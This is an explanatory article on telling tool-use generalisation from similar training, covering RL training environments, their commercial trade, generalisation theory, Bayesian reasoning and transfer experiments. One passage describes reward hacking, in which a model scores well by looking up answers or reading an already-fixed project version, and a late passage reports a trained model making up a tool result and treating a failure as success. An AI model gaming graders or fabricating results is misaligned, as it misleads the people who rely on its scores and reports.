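# How to tell whether a language model's success with an unfamiliar tool comes from generalisation or from similar training

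## How language models learn to use tools

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. It can operate other software because much software accepts written commands. A tool is anything outside the model that it operates by writing text or code, such as a program, an interface, a programming language or a robot's controller. Models now use tools to write software and do office work, and they sometimes do well with a tool that seems new to them.

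Suppose someone gives a text model an unusual drawing program that accepts only typed commands, which move a pen a given distance or turn it by a given angle. The person asks for a bicycle, and the model writes sixty lines of commands that draw a good one. The model may have combined general knowledge of geometry, code and bicycles, or its developer may have had it practise thousands of drawings in a similar program and rewarded the good ones. An observer can't tell which from the drawing alone, so they need to find out how models learn to use tools and what their developers have them practise.

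### How a model operates a tool

A language model only writes text, so it relies on the software around it, called the harness, to operate tools. Before the model starts, the harness adds a description of each tool to the model's input, including the tool's name, its purpose and the details that a command must include. To use a tool, the model writes a call, which is a short piece of text in a fixed format. The harness detects the call, carries out the command and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model can then use that result to write another call, and the process repeats until the model writes a final answer instead.

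*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how software from a company named HUD lets a model operate a program such as a browser, a game or Google Sheets. HUD wraps the program in a container, a sealed package that runs the same way on any machine. A small server lists the calls that the model may make, using MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools. When the model writes click(x,y) or type(text), the server carries out that action in the program and returns an observation of the outcome.

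A model can use the same application through different interfaces. The harness may present the application as a list of named commands, as a web page that the model controls with code, or as a series of screenshots on which the model chooses where to click. A model that has had extensive practice using a spreadsheet through screenshots may therefore have never used the same spreadsheet through named commands.

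The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay fixed throughout this loop. Its skill with a tool therefore comes from training or from the text in its input, which includes the tool's description and the results of earlier calls. A clear description and informative error messages may help a model make some progress with a tool it has never practised using.

### What each stage of training contributes

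Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the internet. The collection includes manuals, source code, tutorials and troubleshooting threads, so a model can learn a lot about a tool without ever operating it. If anyone ever published the drawing program's commands, the model may have been trained on them. Pretraining offers much less practice in making a call, reading the result, noticing an error and trying something else.

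Models learn some of their tool use from demonstrations. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to reproduce the steps of a recorded run in which a person or a model solved a task. Practitioners call such a record a trajectory, and one good trajectory is enough to train on. Around the start of 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. One interviewee said that supervised fine-tuning had been growing, particularly for tool calls. A startup founder told them that labs behind the leaders rely on it more because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up.

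In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, and training makes its high-scoring behaviour more likely. This requires a way to score solutions, but no demonstrations of them. Barber and Denain trace the current wave of RL to OpenAI's o1, which was trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Kourabi and Patel attribute 18 months of OpenAI's progress to this kind of training after pretraining. They say that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same pretrained model, GPT-4o.

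Labs also save successful runs from RL and use them as examples in "mid-training", a stage between pretraining and the final rounds of training. According to Kourabi and Patel, a lab buys a copied website once, reuses it for later models and adds the logs of old runs to the training data. A new model can therefore learn from an earlier model's runs, and someone who checked only the new model's own RL tasks would miss this.

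### Inside one training environment

A training environment is a simulated workplace with tasks, tools and automatic scoring, where a model practises and earns a reward for success. One of Barber and Denain's examples is a copy of Excel, where a typical task is to build a pivot table that summarises revenue by region.

Every attempt starts from the same state, a fresh copy of the spreadsheet program with the raw sales data loaded. The model receives the task as a written prompt. The environment defines the actions the model can take, such as clicking a cell or typing a formula, and returns the changed sheet after each one. When the model finishes, an automatic grader compares its table with a reference solution. In other environments, the grader runs software tests, or a second language model grades the work against a rubric. The result becomes the reward, which in the simplest case is 1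 for success and 0 for failure.

The update comes from comparing many attempts at the same task. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the training program gives attempt *i*, with reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, the weight

*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of all rewards) / (standard deviation of all rewards).

If 2 attempts out of 64 succeed, the mean score is about 0.03 and the standard deviation about 0.17. Each success has a weight of about +5.6 and each failure about −0.18. The update makes the steps of the two successful runs considerably more likely and the steps of the other 62 slightly less likely. If all 64 fail, or all 64 succeed, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task.

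RL of this kind can only strengthen what a model already manages now and then, so labs care a lot about how difficult the tasks are. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model already solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because progress on the easier ones can help the model solve those it currently always fails. Once the model solves a task about 70% of the time, a lab might drop it. A model's first successes with a new tool have to come from pretraining, demonstrations, practice elsewhere or luck, so even a heavily trained skill usually began with a little generalisation.

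The grader is the weak point of a training environment because a model may score highly without doing the task, which practitioners call reward hacking. In a coding environment, the model might look up the answer online or read a later version of the project in which someone has already fixed the bug. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of an environment's quality, and one founder said achieving it takes "many many iterations". If the grader can be exploited, the model gets practice in exploiting it, and a high score is weak evidence of skill with the tool.

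Some environments take months to build by hand, while others are produced largely automatically. Kourabi and Patel describe one of the latter, SWE-rebench, a public collection of programming tasks. Its makers started from about 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) in 30,000 public code projects and kept those that resolved a described problem and came with tests. A language model wrote the installation instructions for each project. The pipeline then ran the tests and accepted a task only if at least one test failed before the change, all the failing tests passed after it, and nothing else broke. That left 21,336 tasks, about one for every twenty pull requests. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, the main public host of such projects, to train its V3.2 model. When there are too few real bugs, a related method, SWE-smith, adds artificial ones to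 working code.

### The trade in environments

Whether a model has practised with a given tool depends a good deal on what labs find worth building or buying. Mathematics and coding came first. By the time of Barber and Denain's interviews, office work such as expense reports, slides and customer records in Salesforce had become a major area of growth. One founder told them that labs look for work that is valuable and easy to measure. Barber and Denain mention copies of Airbnb, Slack, SAP and the Bloomberg terminal that financial traders use. Kourabi and Patel add DoorDash, Gmail, Discord and Microsoft OneDrive, along with environments for chip design, tax accounting and medical records. They also report more spending on photography, music and design. Labs are far more likely to buy a spreadsheet environment than one for an unusual drawing program, but practice with drawing tools can't be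 ruled out.

Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 new companies selling environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Older suppliers of training data such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing also sell them, and labs build their own. Barber and Denain think companies such as Shopify and Stripe, which have partnerships with OpenAI, probably help build environments or tasks around their products, though the details are not public. Google owns Sheets, Docs and Maps, so it does not need to copy them.

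Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, often as their first customer, and that OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall. OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to develop ChatGPT Agent, which operates a browser for its user.

| Item | Typical price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
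| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | around $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Contract with one supplier | often six or seven figures a quarter | Barber and Denain |
| Exclusive rights | roughly 4 to 5 times the ordinary price | Barber and Denain |

A single copied application can support hundreds of tasks. At these prices, a website with a hundred tasks would cost between $40,000 and $220,000. Barber and Denain recount a September 2025 report in The Information, a news outlet, that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That budget would buy over 4,500 such websites even at $220,000 each, if none were exclusive. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how it divided the money, but the sum is large enough to weaken the argument that nobody would bother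 to build practice for a particular tool, if that tool has commercial use. Computing power costs far more than the environments do. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026, and an estimate by the startup Mechanize that a lab spends around $2,400 on computing for each task during RL.

The trade in training environments grew quickly through 2026. The Information reported that Fleet, a two-year-old seller of copied applications, had gone from $1 million in annualised revenue to more than $60 million in under a year, and was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $750 million. In July Mercor bought Deeptune, whose "training gyms" imitate the software that office workers use. Riley (2026), in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, notes that Deeptune was already supplying leading labs, and that Mercor's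 network of experts writes the tasks and checks that run inside such software. In November Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, and said that Deeptune had copied hundreds of business applications in two years. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿*, reports that Mercor's revenue for the first half of the year was $614 million, about 91% of it from companies that develop foundation models. That figure covers all of Mercor's training data and evaluation work, so it is only a loose guide to spending on environments.

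Halluminate, a company with nine employees, makes training environments only for financial work. In *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026), its chief executive said that four of the top five American labs with closed models were paying customers, and that annualised revenue had passed the mid-eight figures. He estimated that environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful for training. In August the company published a test of 88 tasks from a simulated company acquisition, on which the best of seven leading models averaged 51%. Halluminate looks for such failures and builds environments aimed at them. A published failure can therefore lead to new training material, and when a later model succeeds at the same kind of work, much of the improvement may come from that training.

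Labs also hope that the training tasks they buy will improve performance with tools those tasks do not cover. One researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should resemble one another and draw on common skills. A founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but that training on them does less to improve performance on other tasks. Interviewees also expected longer tasks that run across several programs, and Kourabi and Patel describe environments that combine Slack, a browser and a code editor in one task.

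Kourabi and Patel report that most of the startups building these environments keep them closed and supply them to labs under exclusive contracts. Prime Intellect, which runs an open hub for environments, is an exception. Labs have also brought more of the work in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. The lack of any public trace of a practice version of a tool is therefore only weak evidence that none exists. Even the suppliers don't fully know how labs use their environments. Labs use them for RL, for producing demonstrations and, less often, for testing. When Barber and Denain asked a founder about the balance between the first two uses, the founder said it would be "pretty hard to answer". A company can sell a lab a copy of a spreadsheet program without learning which of the lab's models trained on it.

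## What "unfamiliar" means and what one success can prove

Someone who sees a model draw a good bicycle usually can't look up what its developer trained it on. They can still ask how likely the drawing would be with and without training on similar tasks. The answer depends first on what was new to the model.

### What can be new about a tool

The typed drawing program could be new in name only, if it copies a published program under another title. Its command format could be new, if "P 40" moves the pen where most programs use "forward(40)". Its rules could be new, if a positive angle turns the pen clockwise instead of anticlockwise. The goal could be new, if the model has written a lot of code but rarely to make a picture. The program might also require a new skill, such as keeping track of the pen over thirty moves without seeing the canvas. Each of these can be new while the rest are old.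 For example, when a model draws by writing code in an ordinary programming language, the format is old and perhaps only the goal is new.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed such features one at a time in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to look up places and do calculations with simulated tools. One version learned from demonstrations and another through RL, with 6,050 training examples. They then altered the tools in ways that had not appeared in training.

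| What changed | Example | Trained on demonstrations | Trained with RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call format | the label "arguments" becomes "args" | little change | little change |
| Format of results | a text table replaces structured data | little change | little change |
| Tool names | a random label such as Tool_2A3D | large drop | smaller drop |
| A tool's rule | it multiplies by 0.1 instead of 0.5 | often used the old number | mostly adapted |
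| Subject | medical registration replaces addresses | large drop | no comparable drop |
| Order of tools | tool A now needs the output of tool B | steep drop | steep drop |

The documentation in the models' input stated the new order of the tools, but both versions often acted as if the old order still held. Training made this worse. Reversing the order lowered the original model's score by 8.5 percentage points, and lowered the score of the version with 800 steps of training on demonstrations by 28 points. An experimenter who changed only the call format would have concluded that these models could use tools in general, while one who reversed the order would have concluded that they had memorised a routine. Leading models are far larger, so their drops may differ in size.

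Larger models also do worse when their surroundings change. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) kept each task's instruction and grader the same but changed its environment so that a strategy that used to work would fail. For example, they might make the folder where a model normally saves its work read-only. The task remains solvable, but nobody tells the model what has changed. On one set of 140 command-line tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 97.0% to 74.5%, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini fell from 94.5% to 61.9%. The average for seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. GPT-5.5 probably had an advantage, because the researchers used it to build the altered tasks and kept only those that it had solved at least once.

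Making a folder read-only affects a model only if it would have tried to write there. The same change can therefore make a tool much less familiar to one model and make no difference to another, so a description of the tool alone isn't enough to judge how unfamiliar it is.

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems built from language models, separates tests on familiar material from tests on new tasks, new tools and new environments. "New tool" is itself a broad category. The survey credits ToolLLM, a method for training models to use tools, with success on a set of software interfaces that did not overlap with its training set. The names and functions in such a test are new, but the model has already practised reading a description and writing a matching call during training.

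### Training contexts and test contexts

Reinforcement learning researchers have a formal way to state what differs between training and test. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use it to cover cases where a system faces new environments with no further training on them. They call it a contextual Markov decision process and write it as

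*M* = (*S′*, *A*, *O*, *R*, *T*, *C*, *φ*, *p*(*s′*|*c*), *p*(*c*)).

Most of these symbols describe an ordinary environment. *S′* is the set of situations that can arise, *A* the set of actions, *T* the rule for how an action changes the situation, and *R* the reward. The function *φ* turns the situation into an observation from the set *O*, which is all the system sees. The addition is *C*, a set of contexts. Each context *c* picks one environment from a collection and stays fixed throughout an attempt. *p*(*c*) is how often each context comes up, and *p*(*s′*|*c*) is how likely each starting situation is in a given context. For drawing programs, a context might specify the size of the canvas, the names of the commands, the direction of a positive turn and the picture to draw.

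The researcher then chooses two sets of contexts, *C*<sub>train</sub> for training and *C*<sub>test</sub> for testing. Let π be the trained system's way of choosing actions, and let *J*(π, *C*) be its average total reward over the contexts in *C*. The generalisation gap is

gap(π) = *J*(π, *C*<sub>train</sub>) − *J*(π, *C*<sub>test</sub>).

The standard procedure in Procgen, a set of simple video games, is to train on 200 levels of a game for 25 million steps and test on the full range of levels. If a model averaged 0.85 on the drawing programs it had practised with and 0.60 on others, the gap between the two scores would be 0.25.

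A small gap does not guarantee skill. Kirk and colleagues point out that a system that acts at random does equally badly on both sets, so its gap is about zero. The gap may also be small because the test contexts are easier. Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting the gap only alongside the test score.

The formalism assumes that the available actions are the same in every context. This assumption can hold even when a new tool brings new commands, because a language model's only action is to write text. A new command can then count as a change in *T*, the rule for what the text does. A harder problem is that *C*<sub>train</sub> has to be known. Someone testing a released model can measure *J*(π, *C*<sub>test</sub>) but can't compute the gap, or even be sure that their test contexts lie outside the training set.

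### Why nobody can measure how far away a tool is

A measure of how far each tool is from the training set would be useful, so that we could say one is twice as far as another. Such distances make sense in some simulations. If a robot trains on floors with friction between 0.2 and 0.6, a floor at 0.4 is inside the range and one at 0.9 is well outside it. Kirk and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, in which each value appears in training but the combination does not. For example, a model might train on small canvases with clockwise turns and large canvases with anticlockwise turns, then be tested on a small canvas with anticlockwise turns.

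These measurements work because the designer chose the settings and knows their ranges. Many environments instead generate each level from a random number, so level 17 is no more similar to level 18 than to level 9,000. Kirk and colleagues found no single assumption across the field about how contexts relate to each other. Of the 55 environments they counted as suitable for testing generalisation, 42 varied the starting situation and only 19 varied the rules for how situations change, mainly because it is easier to rearrange a simulated world than to give it adjustable rules. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence*, criticises researchers for still treating context as one undivided, unchanging thing, and proposes a taxonomy of contexts.

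Language models make the problem much worse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, notes that a broad training mixture makes many targets less exotic but is usually too opaque for anyone to state which targets it covers. It also notes that the scoring rule can shift. A model might draw bicycles that a person recognises at once and still score badly if the grader compares each line with a reference picture.

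Researchers who want to be sure that something is new to a model often train a small model themselves. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), the experimenters trained a model from scratch on short stories written by GPT-4, which they expected to contain no typing errors. They could then insert errors and be fairly sure that these were new to the model. Nobody can do that with a finished commercial model. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle images and text, checks closed models indirectly, by comparing whether their scores fall on the same material and in the same way as those of open models. A similar drop suggests that the material is new to the closed models too, but material can also be hard without being new.

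When the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that publishes tests of reasoning, designed a set of puzzle games, it needed a working measure of how similar they were. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes comparing games by the length of the programs that solve them. Suppose two games each need a 200-line program. If one program of 200 lines or fewer, half the combined length, can solve both, the games probably have too much in common.

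This is a sensible way to keep a collection varied, but it only compares games the designers have access to, and that doesn't include a lab's training set. Program length also doesn't necessarily match how difficult a game is for a model. Reversing two tools might change a solution program by only a line or two, yet both of the models that Lv and colleagues trained failed after that change.

### New to the model and new to its developer

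François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, drew a further distinction in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* between system-centric generalisation, which is success in situations that the system itself has not met, and developer-aware generalisation, which is success in situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. He was concerned that skill at a task is weak evidence of a system's ability to generalise if the developer can produce that skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data.

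A chess program with hand-written endgame rules can handle endgames it has never encountered. This counts as generalisation by the system-centric standard but not by the developer-aware standard, because the program's author did the generalising when writing the rules.

Something similar happens with language models when the preparation goes into the harness. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a hand-made harness on a known ARC-AGI-3 environment, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness builder's understanding of the known environment did not help in the unfamiliar one. The official leaderboard therefore excludes custom harnesses and gives every model the same instructions.

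Preparation through training is harder to exclude. The ARC Prize Foundation describes how a developer could train for its two earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, without seeing the private questions. Both tests use puzzles made of small grids of coloured cells. A model invents similar puzzles, solves them and checks the answers, and the developer trains it on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, the training puzzles cover the range of possible puzzles so densely that the model hardly needs to adapt to a private one. Each private puzzle is still new to the model, but it is the same kind of puzzle the model trained on.

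The foundation thinks this has happened. The puzzles store colours as numbers. The foundation's prompt didn't include the name of the test or which number stood for which colour, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, which is the correct code. That is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show how much of the score came from that training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on its 2025 competition, leaves open whether the overlap was accidental.

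By Chollet's stricter standard, whether a model's drawing of a bicycle counts as generalisation depends on what its developer foresaw. Outsiders rarely know this, and a large lab may not know it either without a search, because one team may have bought drawing tasks that the people testing the model have never heard of. For most purposes it is more useful to ask what the model was trained on and treat the developer's intentions as a separate matter.

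### What one success is worth

There are three possible explanations for how the model drew the bicycle. Under narrow training, the developer trained the model on this drawing program. Under family training, the developer trained it on similar programs but not on this one. With no close training, the model relied on general knowledge of code, geometry and bicycles. These explanations don't overlap and together cover every case, so their probabilities add up to 1.

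Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation after the success:

P(explanation | success) = P(explanation) × P(success | explanation) / P(success).

P(success) is the sum of P(explanation) × P(success | explanation) over the three explanations, which are narrow training, family training and no close training. To illustrate with unmeasured numbers, suppose each explanation starts with a probability of one third, and the model would succeed with probability 0.9 after narrow training, 0.9 after family training and 0.3 with no close training. After the success, narrow training and family training each have a probability of 0.43, and no close training has 0.14. The success is evidence against no close training, but it can't separate narrow from family training, because both made it equally likely.

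The observer now tries a variant test, in which the program works differently. For example, it might measure turns from the top of the canvas instead of from the pen's current direction. Suppose a model with narrow training passes with probability 0.2, and a model with either family training or no close training passes with probability 0.8.

| Explanation | At first | After the success | If it also passes the variant | If it fails the variant |
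|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow training | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Family training | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| No close training | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

Passing the variant is strong evidence against narrow training, but the odds of family training to no close training stay at 3 to 1. The pass therefore rules out little more than memorisation of one program, and it doesn't show that the model can generalise.

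The choice of variant matters as much as the result. A useful variant is one that a narrowly trained model would probably fail. Lv and colleagues' trained models handled a new label in the call format, so a narrowly trained model might also pass that kind of variant with probability 0.8, in which case the result would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

The starting probabilities matter too, and they should reflect what labs are likely to buy. For a popular spreadsheet program, the probability of narrow training should start above a third. For an obscure drawing program, an observer might start with 0.1 for narrow training, 0.3 for family training and 0.6 for no close training. After the same success and the same variant, these probabilities become 0.05, 0.57 and 0.38.

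The most important number is probably the 0.3 chance that a model would succeed with no close training. That chance rises as models improve. If a strong model had a 0.8 chance of drawing the bicycle from general knowledge alone, its success would move the three equal probabilities only to about 0.35, 0.35 and 0.31. A success from a weak model is therefore better evidence of close training than the same success from a strong one.

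Selection weakens the evidence in a similar way, because people tend to share the best of several attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.3, at least one of ten will succeed with probability 0.97. A single picture chosen from ten attempts is therefore almost no evidence about the training. The success rate over all ten would be much more informative.

### Whether the contrast is a false one

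One might object that generalisation and similar training are not rival explanations. A language model gets all its abilities from training, and developers produce generalisation by training it on many different things. If training on similar tools lets a model use a tool that was absent from its training, then the model has generalised.

In two studies, broad practice produced success beyond the practised cases. Lv and colleagues added altered examples to their training demonstrations, but left out the alterations used in their test. In one part of that test, a tool kept its familiar name but its description was changed to forbid its use. This change lowered the model's performance by 50.4 percentage points without the new training and by 4.1 with it. Singh and colleagues likewise found that training in altered environments improved performance on altered tasks held out of training.

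In *Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast interview from November 2025, Patel described two ways a developer could respond when a model excels at programming contests but shows poor judgement in ordinary software work. The developer could add training environments for that work, or find a way for a model to learn from one environment and improve at something else.

Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another AI company, answered by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career, and Sutskever thought that current models resembled the first. He suspected that labs, perhaps unintentionally, take ideas for training environments from the tests they want to score well on. The comparison is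 only an analogy, and Sutskever doubted that pretraining has any counterpart in a human life, but it shows why two models with the same score might be expected to perform differently on a new task.

Training on similar tools is one way to produce generalisation, so the useful question is how far that generalisation extends. If the model succeeded because it had practised with many programs that move a pen, it should do well with another pen program, but there is less reason to expect success with an invented language for knitting patterns. If it succeeded without such closely related training, the same general ability should help with knitting nearly as much as with drawing.

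After the variant test, the odds were 3 to 1 in favour of family training over no close training. Suppose, again for illustration, that a model would manage the knitting language with probability 0.3 under family training and 0.6 with no close training. A success would lower the odds to 3 to 2, and a second success, with another unrelated tool, would lower them to 3 to 4. A failure on the knitting language would instead raise the initial 3 to 1 odds to about 5 to 1.

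This test works only if the knitting language lies outside the family, and an observer who doesn't know the training set has to guess where the family ends. For example, the developer might have included textile patterns among its drawing tasks. This uncertainty matters little to a company that only wants a model to operate pen programs, since family training would serve it well. But if a company's software resembles nothing on the market, success with a drawing program is a reason to trust the model with that software only if the ability extends beyond drawing.

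## Experiments that train on some environments and test on others

Outside observers have to guess what a released model was trained on. Researchers who train a model themselves can choose its training environments, hold others out, and test it on both. They measure transfer as the change in the model's score in a held-out environment from before training to after.

Instruction following is a small example. IFEval, a test from 2023, has 25 kinds of instruction that a program can easily check, such as writing in capitals or keeping to a length. Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, made a second test, IFBench, from kinds that IFEval lacks. It has 58, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). Pyatkin and colleagues found that most models had overfitted to a small set of instructions and did worse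 on new ones. They then trained models with RL on more kinds of instruction, using a training set in which the checking programs supply the reward, as *LIFT* (2026) describes. IFBench remained difficult even after this training. Practice with some formatting rules carried over poorly to others, although a person would need much the same skill to follow either.

### New tasks and new environments

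Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, ran this kind of experiment with tools. They trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with about 3 and 7 billion weights, in an experiment with five text environments. In WebShop, the model shops for a product that matches a description. In SearchQA, it answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft, it crafts items from the game Minecraft, in ALFWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it moves around a simple grid. Scores run from 0 to 100 and average eight attempts at each task.

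They first tested new tasks in a known environment, splitting each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how well the untrained 7B model did on them. Training that model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Training on hard tasks raised it to 81.4, so practising at the right difficulty added very little to the benefit of practising with the shop. The carry-over was weaker in SearchQA, where training on easy tasks raised the hard score from 10.4 to 21.1 and training on hard tasks raised it to 27.0.

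The results were different in new environments. Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model in one environment at a time and tested it in all five.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
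| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

The average gain was 41.5 points in the environment used for training and 3.4 points in the others. For the 3B model, the averages were 50.7 and 3.3.

The largest gain in a held-out environment was in WebShop, where performance rose from 28.6 to 47.1 after training in SearchQA. Before training, the model tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search bar. After practising with a search engine, it searched for the important details and was better at picking them out of the results. This is a clear case of family training, because both environments reward skilled use of a search box.

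These scores can stand in for the probabilities in Bayes' rule if we treat WebShop's average score, which includes partial credit, as a success rate. A 7B model then completes a WebShop task with a probability of roughly 0.87 after narrow training, 0.47 after training in SearchQA and 0.29 with neither. If the three explanations start out equally likely, one success changes their probabilities to about 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18. A single success is therefore modest evidence of narrow training, even though narrow training triples the score.

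Training in BabyAI lowered the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3 but raised the 3B model's from 15.3 to 28.4, so the effect of one environment on another can change direction between two sizes of the same model. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the 7B model came to depend on the list. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the 3B model improved.

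Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in two environments in succession, for all 20 ordered pairs. The model usually kept what it had learned in the first. After training in WebShop and then TextCraft, it scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly more than the 80.9 it scored after training in TextCraft alone, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. Training in all five environments one after another did about as well as mixing them.

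The order of training mattered more in environments the model had not trained on. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a score 15.6 points higher in TextCraft, and 10 points higher in ALFWorld, than training in the reverse order. Even a complete list of a model's training environments would therefore leave some doubt about how well it should perform in a new one.

### When practice elsewhere lowers the score

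In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found mostly losses. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, in WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, which resembles ALFWorld but is set in a laboratory and allows more actions.

The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so its scores there could hardly drop. The researchers therefore prepared two starting models. One had 20 steps of RL in WebShop. The other learned from demonstrations: expert runs in SciWorld and the model's own runs in ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained each starting model in one environment for 150 steps and repeated every experiment three times. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for the model that started from demonstrations.

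| RL environment | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

All twelve held-out scores fell. With the other starting model, four out of six fell and two rose slightly.

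How similar two environments looked was a poor predictor of transfer between them. ALFWorld (a household) and SciWorld (a laboratory) both involve moving around rooms and handling objects, yet training on ALFWorld lowered the SciWorld score more than training on the box puzzle Sokoban did.

Liu and colleagues noticed that the environments that did the least damage gave the model a lot of text at each step and required long plans. A pattern across four environments could easily be a coincidence, so they tested part of it. In half of the training runs, they added irrelevant details to what the model read, such as the colour of a wall. For the model that started from demonstrations and trained in WebShop, this raised the ALFWorld score from 17.0% to 25.8%, above the baseline. Most of the other gains were smaller and a few scores fell, but the combined held-out score improved for every starting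 model and training environment they tried.

The researchers also compared training with and without written reasoning before each action. Starting from the model with 20 steps of WebShop practice, they trained one version in ALFWorld with reasoning and another without it. The two reached 73% and 77% in ALFWorld. In WebShop, the version with reasoning scored 15.2% and the one without it scored 0.8%. Two models can therefore perform similarly with the tool they practised on but very differently with another. Reasoning did not always help, though, as models trained in WebShop did better at Sokoban without it.

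Training in ALFWorld slightly improved WebShop scores for Xi and colleagues but lowered them for Liu and colleagues, and it isn't obvious why. The score of Xi's 7B Qwen model rose from 28.6 to 34.3, while the score of Liu's Llama model, which had already practised in WebShop, fell from 34.4 to 15.2. The Llama model had only just acquired its WebShop skill, so it may have had more to forget. But the Qwen model kept its WebShop skill when it later trained in TextCraft. Perhaps 20 steps of practice produce a more fragile skill than training until the score levels off. The studies also used different model families and training settings, so the direction of transfer remains hard to predict.

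### Demonstrations compared with RL

The experiment in which Lv and colleagues altered one feature at a time also lets us compare demonstrations with RL in detail. They replaced place names with random letters so that the model could not answer from memory, and used different places for training and testing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the end of training, averaged across tools where they applied a change to several tools in turn.

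| Test | Untrained | Demonstrations | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Request reworded | 20.9 | 78.3 | 74.8 |
| Request padded with irrelevant text | 14.0 | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| New call format | 31.8 | 81.6 | 92.4 |
| Random tool names | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Familiar tool forbidden, substitute provided | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| New format for results | 29.3 | 82.2 | 90.5 |
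| Tool returns nothing | 19.8 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| Tool returns an error | 22.2 | 55.3 | 67.7 |
| Tool's reply names a replacement | 23.1 | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| New multiplier in a price tool | 29.2 | 72.7 | 92.4 |
| Medical registration replaces addresses | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |
| Order of tools reversed | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |

RL held up better than training on demonstrations under most changes to the tools and their replies. When a tool returned a message that it was obsolete and named a replacement, the RL-trained model switched and lost about 2 points, while the model trained on demonstrations lost 25. The latter often treated the message as a success, made up a result and continued with its original plan.

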